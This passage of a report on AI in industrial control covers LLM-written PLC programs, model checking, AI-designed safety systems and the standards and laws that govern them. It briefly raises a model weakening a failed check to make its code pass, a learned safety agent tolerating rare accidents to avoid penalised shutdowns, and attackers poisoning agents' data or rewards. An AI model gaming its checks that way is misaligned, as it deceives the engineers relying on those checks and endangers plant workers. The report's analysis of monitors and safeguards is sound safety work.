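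Model checking seldom finished. Agents4PLC had 120 seconds to check the properties of each draft. It verified the programs for 11 tasks and timed out on 69. The verified programs completed 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule, while programs whose checks timed out broke a rule in 85 of 354 cases. This difference does not show how much the checking contributed, because the verified tasks may have been easier. A plant can spend hours checking a planned update, but the extra time may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues gave LLM4PLC's 63 timed-out checks 300 seconds each, 61 timed out again.

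Another weakness of LLM4PLC is that its model checker examines a formal model of the plan, which the language model writes, instead of the finished program. If the language model made a mistake when turning the plan into the program, a proof about the plan does not apply to the program.

In a separate trial on 18 tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program for two tasks, LLM4PLC for five, and Agents4PLC and SemaPLC for ten each. These revisions can correct only the faults that a system's checks find. None of the systems received results from the simulated plant while writing its program, so the benchmark does not show whether such feedback would help.

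PLCWorld's simulator leaves out contact forces, and nobody has compared its responses with measurements from real machines. Every run starts with the program's memory reset, so the results do not cover changes to a program in a running plant. Stronger models will probably score higher, but that would not remove the problem in the next example.

### When the program and its checks share a misreading

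All three failures among the verified Agents4PLC cases came from one program, which was meant to release a part from a gripper onto a receiver. The specification included a signal confirming that the receiver had the part. GPT-5.5 used it as a signal that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for it before opening the gripper. But the signal could come only after the gripper had opened, so the gripper stayed shut in all three conditions.

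GPT-5.5 had also written the formal properties, and they contained the same mistake of requiring the signal before the gripper opened. The program satisfied these properties. The model checker did not expose the deadlock because it had no model of the plant and allowed the signal to turn on at any time.

This failure was harmless because a part only stayed in a gripper, and one example does not show how often such misreadings occur. But the same kind of misreading could make the tank overflow. Suppose the tank's specification is "when the level switch turns on, shut the inlet for ten seconds", and a model interprets this as ten seconds from the moment the switch turns on. The model writes the faulty program described earlier, a test with a five-second signal, and a property that the inlet stays shut for 100 scans after the switch turns on. The program passes both checks, but the tank overflows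 if the switch stays on long enough.

This is a common-cause failure in which the shared component is the model's interpretation of the text. Agents4PLC already hid the code from the step that wrote the properties, but the mistake still occurred because both steps used the same model and the same text.

### How to separate the checks from the program

The best source of properties is the plant's hazard analysis. An engineer who starts from the overflow arrives at the rule "the inlet is never open while the level switch is on" without reading the sentence about ten seconds. This rule also catches mistakes in the specification, which a property derived from the specification cannot do. Hazard analysis covers only the hazards that somebody has identified, and it would not have caught the error that left the part in the gripper. The plant still needs to test whether ordinary functions do their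 job.

A second model from another company can help because it may interpret the specification differently from the first. The engineer can use any disagreement between the two to find which sentence to clarify. But if a sentence is misleading, both models may misread it in the same way. The person who wrote the specification is a better judge because they know what it was supposed to mean.

CERN's PLCverif gives engineers standard patterns for stating requirements. It works from the program itself, so it does not rely on a formal model written by the language model, as LLM4PLC does. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports that PLCverif has been in production use since 2019. However, it checks whatever property it is given, even one based on a misreading of the requirement.

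A person should therefore review the properties before the model writes any code. There are usually far fewer properties than lines of code, and a reviewer who has not yet seen the program is less likely to adopt its interpretation. The reviewer should ask what each signal means and when the plant can produce it. Those questions would probably have exposed the mistake about the receiver. After the review, the model should not have permission to change the properties, because weakening a failed check may be the easiest way to pass it.

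Engineers can test the properties with deliberately faulty programs, as Kim and colleagues did with their benchmark. For the tank, one version could open the inlet while the switch is on, another could ignore the switch, and a third could start the counter only once. If any of these programs passes the checks, a property is missing or wrong. This test takes little time and doesn't rely on the model to interpret the specification.

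A simulated plant adds another check if the model that wrote the control program did not also write the simulator. The simulator exposed the gripper's deadlock because its receiver followed the specification's intended meaning. If GPT-5.5 had also written the simulator, the receiver might have sent its signal too early, and the faulty program would have worked in simulation.

### Should AI design the safety system's program?

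The safety instrumented system is supposed to protect the plant when the control program is wrong. Schneider Electric has patented a way to use AI to design that protection. *AI-Powered Safety* (Leonida, 2025) describes two agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated copy of a plant. One agent changes conditions such as pressure to cause failures, and the other tries to prevent them with measures such as alarms and shutdowns. The system can then design and test a program for the safety controller.

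At present, process safety experts identify the hazards and decide which layer of protection should handle each one. The safety team writes the requirements, and the safety controller's program must meet them.

The argument for using AI is strongest at the first step. Experts tend to look for accidents like those they have experienced, and the plant loses their knowledge when they retire. A program can try far more combinations of faults than a team of experts can. Protection that responds to one value at a time can miss these combinations, as in two of the PLCBench processes.

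The main objection is that both agents learn from the same simulator. If it leaves out a chemical reaction that starts at 180°C, the first agent cannot cause the resulting accident in training, so the second cannot learn to prevent it. More training in the same simulator would not help. The reward can also weaken the protection if it penalizes shutdowns, because the second agent may then allow a rare accident to avoid frequent stops. Leonida also warns that an attacker could feed the agents false data or alter their rewards to build a weakness into the protection before anyone installs it.

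Schneider's approach keeps people in charge and treats the AI as an additional check. Leonida reports no test results, so it is unclear how many hazards the agents find that experts would miss.

It is safer to rely on the first agent than on the second. If the first reports that a stuck valve and a failed pump together overheat a reactor, engineers can examine that scenario, and a false report only takes up some of their time. If the second leaves a hazard out of the shutdown program, nothing draws attention to the omission. Writing the program by hand also takes relatively little work, since Halang and Śnieżek found that an emergency shutdown needs only four kinds of block. It therefore seems sensible to let AI add hazards to the experts' list, but to have people decide what the safety system must do and write its program. Having people do this matters even more if a language model wrote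 the ordinary control program, because a safety program from the same model could contain the same mistakes.

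## What do safety standards, official guidance and law require?

Schneider wants AI to design shutdown programs, which need stronger evidence than any other program in the plant. Most of the rules for that evidence predate learned controllers. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 applies it to refineries, chemical works and other process plants.

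Neither standard is law by itself. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the software company Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Compliance with a harmonised standard is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with EU law. Manufacturers still often pay an outside body to confirm that a component meets IEC 61508. The industry sometimes calls this assessment safety certification.

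### What a safety function has to prove

Under IEC 61511, a team lists the hazards, decides which layer of protection handles each one, and assigns every safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). The ordinary control system can stay uncertified if the safety system is separate enough that faults in the control system cannot compromise it.

The standard also limits how far a plant may rely on uncertified controls. The hazard analysis may not assume that they fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If the plant counts them as a layer of protection, it may credit them with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A good operating record does not lift these limits, so the four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi would not allow the plant to use a weaker safety system.

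Evidence for a SIL has two main parts. One is the probability that the hardware will fail when needed, calculated for one and two channels in the section on independence. The other concerns design errors, which failure rates don't describe. For these, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specifying, writing and testing software, with stricter methods at higher SILs. These methods suit learned models poorly, because a model's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification it could be checked against.

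IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation before they modify a safety system. They must then return to the earliest stage that the change affects and repeat the work from there, including validation. If a plant doubles the flow through the tank's inlet valve, that stage is the hazard analysis. Owners must also compare how often each safety function acts with the frequency its designers assumed. This comparison should reveal whether a learned controller relies on the trip.

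The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers AI only briefly. It recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions of SIL 2 or higher, and it contains no method for assessing a trained model.

### Security zones

A SIL certificate is poor evidence that a controller can withstand a deliberate attack. IEC 61508 requires designers to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis but leaves security requirements to other standards, chiefly IEC 62443, according to *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, Genorma's summary of the third edition.

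IEC 62443 groups a plant's computers into zones by their security needs and controls the connections between zones, which it calls conduits. Safety equipment belongs in its own zone. The shared workstation at Petro Rabigh was a conduit between two zones that should have had almost no connections between them.

Each zone receives a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with sophisticated means and extensive resources. The levels describe the attacker rather than a failure probability, so intruders are not treated as random faults.

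Two of the standard's system requirements are close to output and setpoint checks. The control system must be able to validate the content of any input that directly affects control, such as a tank setpoint of 3.2 m. It must also be able to put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. But the plant still has to work out the limit for the setpoint and choose the predetermined state, and a wrong choice could satisfy the wording of the requirements.

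### Six places for AI, three classes of technology

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) was the first international attempt to connect AI with these safety standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it without changes. The report sets no requirements and presents its classification as an example.

It first asks where the AI is used. The last column below applies its definitions to the tank:

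| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make the decision | A neural network decides when to trip the inlet |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making the decision | A model looks for faults in the trip's level sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip program |
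| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model designs a display that advises the operator to trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller sets the inflow and so changes how often the trip acts |
| D | Outside, and kept from having any effect | A model forecasts demand from exported data |

The technology then falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology, such as a simple linear formula with hand-chosen numbers, under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but those methods exist. For class III, there is no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into class II or III.

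A class III model is acceptable only at level D, and the report identifies no suitable methods for it at levels A to C. At those levels, the report restricts class I and II models to learning that takes place before installation. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant is therefore also acceptable only at level D.

Level C matters most for learned controllers. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The tank's policy raises that demand by requesting full inflow every day. This can change the SIL, because IEC 61508 grades a function that acts at most once a year by its chance of failing when needed, and one that acts more often by its failures per hour. The single protection channel calculated earlier falls within SIL 2 on the first scale but only SIL 1 on the second, even though the hardware is the same.

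A plant can try to move its AI from level C to level D by controlling the AI's behaviour. If ordinary PLC rules keep the policy below 2.7 m, the policy alone should never cause a trip at 2.81 m. This argument fails if the rules and the AI rely on the same faulty sensor, so an assessor would want to examine the rules closely.

### A conventional component in charge

TR 5469 states that a robust architecture is better than relying only on improvements to the AI. It describes three arrangements, which a designer can combine: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that confines the AI to a safe range, and several AI models whose outputs are combined by voting.

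The first two correspond to the fallback controller and the safety filter. For the backup, a monitor can check whether the AI's inputs resemble its training data or its outputs stay inside a known boundary. In a slow-responding process, the monitor must also confirm that the plant can still reach a safe state. The monitor may use AI too, but the designer must then justify its independence from the AI it monitors.

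The report warns that a supervisor with simple limits can restrict the AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter. For processes with inertia, it suggests barrier functions, but notes that the safe regions they produce are usually conservative. This is a real objection to guarding AI with a crude certified limit, because a plant has little reason to install a learned controller if it must restrict it until it behaves like the old one.

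Voting is the weakest of the three for this purpose because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The report recommends using different teams, training data and hardware to reduce this risk.

A human supervisor is also possible, but may not always help, according to the report. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be going too slowly.

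### The successor, and a new IEC 61508

Requirements are due in a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, records the reason for the project: the existing general safety standards do not comprehensively address AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page for the first part, lists what it will cover:

- AI used within a safety function
- conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe
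- AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions

The second item is the arrangement at the tank, and the third covers language models that write trip programs. The specification will also address security threats, though BSI describes this part as general considerations.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still unfinished in mid-2026. Comments on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a Serbian listing. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still called ISO 22440 a draft. The slides refer to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would help an engineer decide how far to trust a model that writes or tests safety code.

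The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. According to BSI, the new edition's draft scope includes class I algorithms directly and class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440, with no such route for class III. DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, an Albanian listing, shows the second part registered for formal approval as a final draft on 29 May 2026, with the next step dated 21 August. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, a manufacturer with a class II model will have a standard that refers to unfinished requirements.

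A technical specification has less standing than an international standard, but the difference may matter little in practice. Myklebust and colleagues, who include members of the standards committees, expect certification bodies to "require" both.

### What the agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance that deals directly with industrial plants. It states that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require.

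The guidance's strongest operational advice is to limit AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and delay. The agencies also want owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required performance. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend the intervention points described in the first section. Each owner chooses the thresholds, so two plants could follow the guidance and have very different protection.

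The guidance's section on failsafe mechanisms starts from the premise that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for it to fail. It recommends that owners add these failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, including instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and that the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. For the tank, a written procedure might specify who switches the policy off, what level the PLC then holds, and how operators run the tank by hand if the PLC has failed too. The guidance also recommends logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from an operator's.

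The *OperAItor* scenarios showed that a person may have little time to approve a plan. Where the AI acts within milliseconds, "limit active control" has to mean restricting the AI to a narrow permitted range and checking its actions automatically.

In April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. The document is not specifically about AI, but it covers control changes more thoroughly than most security guidance. It recommends that engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review every change before managers authorise it, and that the plant take a full backup immediately before and after the change. The process therefore checks the safety of a change as well as its sender and file.

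CISA's zero-trust guidance recommends separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. An AI controlling a tank could then be allowed to change the level setpoint but not the alarm threshold. The guidance also calls for emergency access, because a failed login during an accident would be dangerous.

The December guidance expressly creates no obligations, so an owner can ignore it without breaking any law. After an accident, however, a court or insurer might ask why the owner did not follow it.

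### Binding law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its main duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, a group that Myklebust and colleagues single out. They also include AI used as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after installation.

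These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is not clear whether the tank's AI counts as a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property, as a faulty inflow controller's could. But for infrastructure such as waterworks, the Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or equipment and are not needed for normal operation. An AI that decided when to trip would fit that description, but one that sets the inflow probably does not, because it is needed for normal operation.

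The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of interventions in that software. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers need an outside body to certify safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation applies more clearly to a robot or a packaging line than to a whole chemical plant.

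Electricity grids have had binding rules on software changes for longer. In the United States, owners of important grid equipment must follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. One standard, CIP-010, requires them to authorise and document changes to their more important control systems and to confirm afterwards that the security controls still work. Where the supplier provides a way to do so, owners must also verify who supplied the software and that it has not been altered. None of these checks tests whether the software operates equipment correctly, so a program that opens the wrong breaker could pass them all. A grid operator that wants such a test has to add it.

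### Which parts of the tank plant need certification?

Suppose a learned controller sets the tank's inflow through the PLC, and a safety filter trims its commands. A separate trip has its own float switch, logic and shut-off valve. The hazard analysis assumes that the level rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. Protection must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000.

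If the trip provides all of this reduction, it needs SIL 3, which the two channels calculated earlier would reach counting only hardware failures. The owner can credit the uncertified filter with at most a factor of ten. With that full credit, the trip needs a factor of 200, which is SIL 2, and a single channel is just enough. The owner can claim the credit only if whatever made the level rise could not also disable the filter. A filter that runs on the same PLC or reads the same level sensor would probably get no credit.

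| Part of the plant | Evidence needed under IEC 61511 |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | No SIL, as long as the hazard analysis does not rely on it |
| PLC and its ordinary program | No SIL, but no credit for failing less than once in about 11 years |
| Safety filter, counted for a factor of ten or less | No SIL, but proof that it is independent of the cause |
| Safety filter, counted for more | A SIL for the whole path, including its sensor and valve |
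| Separate trip | SIL 2 or SIL 3, as calculated above |
| Language model that helped write the trip program | Evidence that the tool's errors cannot reach the finished program undetected |

The plant certifies the validator instead of the AI controller. This is much more practical because the validator is small and rarely changes, while the controller may need retraining next year. To be certified, the controller would also have to meet the class II requirements in TS 22440, which are not yet settled.

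If a process has no simple safe state, as with a reactor whose reaction must continue, its safety function may need a certified fallback controller, which can cost far more than a float switch and a valve. The certificate, like any validator's rules, covers only the hazards that somebody listed.

The cheapest way to protect the tank may be the overflow pipe described earlier, which contains no software to certify. This fits IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices.

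### Retraining, and other gaps

No text yet specifies how much of the validation a plant must repeat after retraining a model. TR 5469 explains that a controller that keeps improving itself undermines its earlier tests, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. It does not specify how many test cases to run or how small a change must be for the old results to still count. Myklebust and colleagues outline extra stages for AI inside a safety system, including a decision on when to retrain, and note that existing safety standards do not cover these stages. Their proposed architecture adds a component that supplies retrained and re-verified models under human supervision.

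The AI Act, as adopted, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment. A provider could describe an entire retraining programme this way, and a regulator would then have to decide how precise the description must be. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that engineers retrain twice a year and freeze in between.

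Retraining the tank's policy leaves the trip's proof intact, but it can invalidate the assumption that the level rises dangerously only once in ten years. Before installing the new policy, the owner should run it on recorded and simulated cases, count how often the filter or trip would have acted, and revisit the hazard analysis if the count has risen.

The April guidance calls for a review and an authorisation before every change. A plant owner cannot do this if the provider of a cloud-based language model updates it unannounced. To follow the guidance, the owner needs a contract that fixes the model's version, or a model that runs on the plant's own computers.

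The classification also leaves much to judgement. A manufacturer who places a neural network in class II can look to TS 22440 for requirements, while one who places the same network in class III has no accepted way to use it in a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to choose class II, so the assessor should decide, but assessors have little experience with such models.
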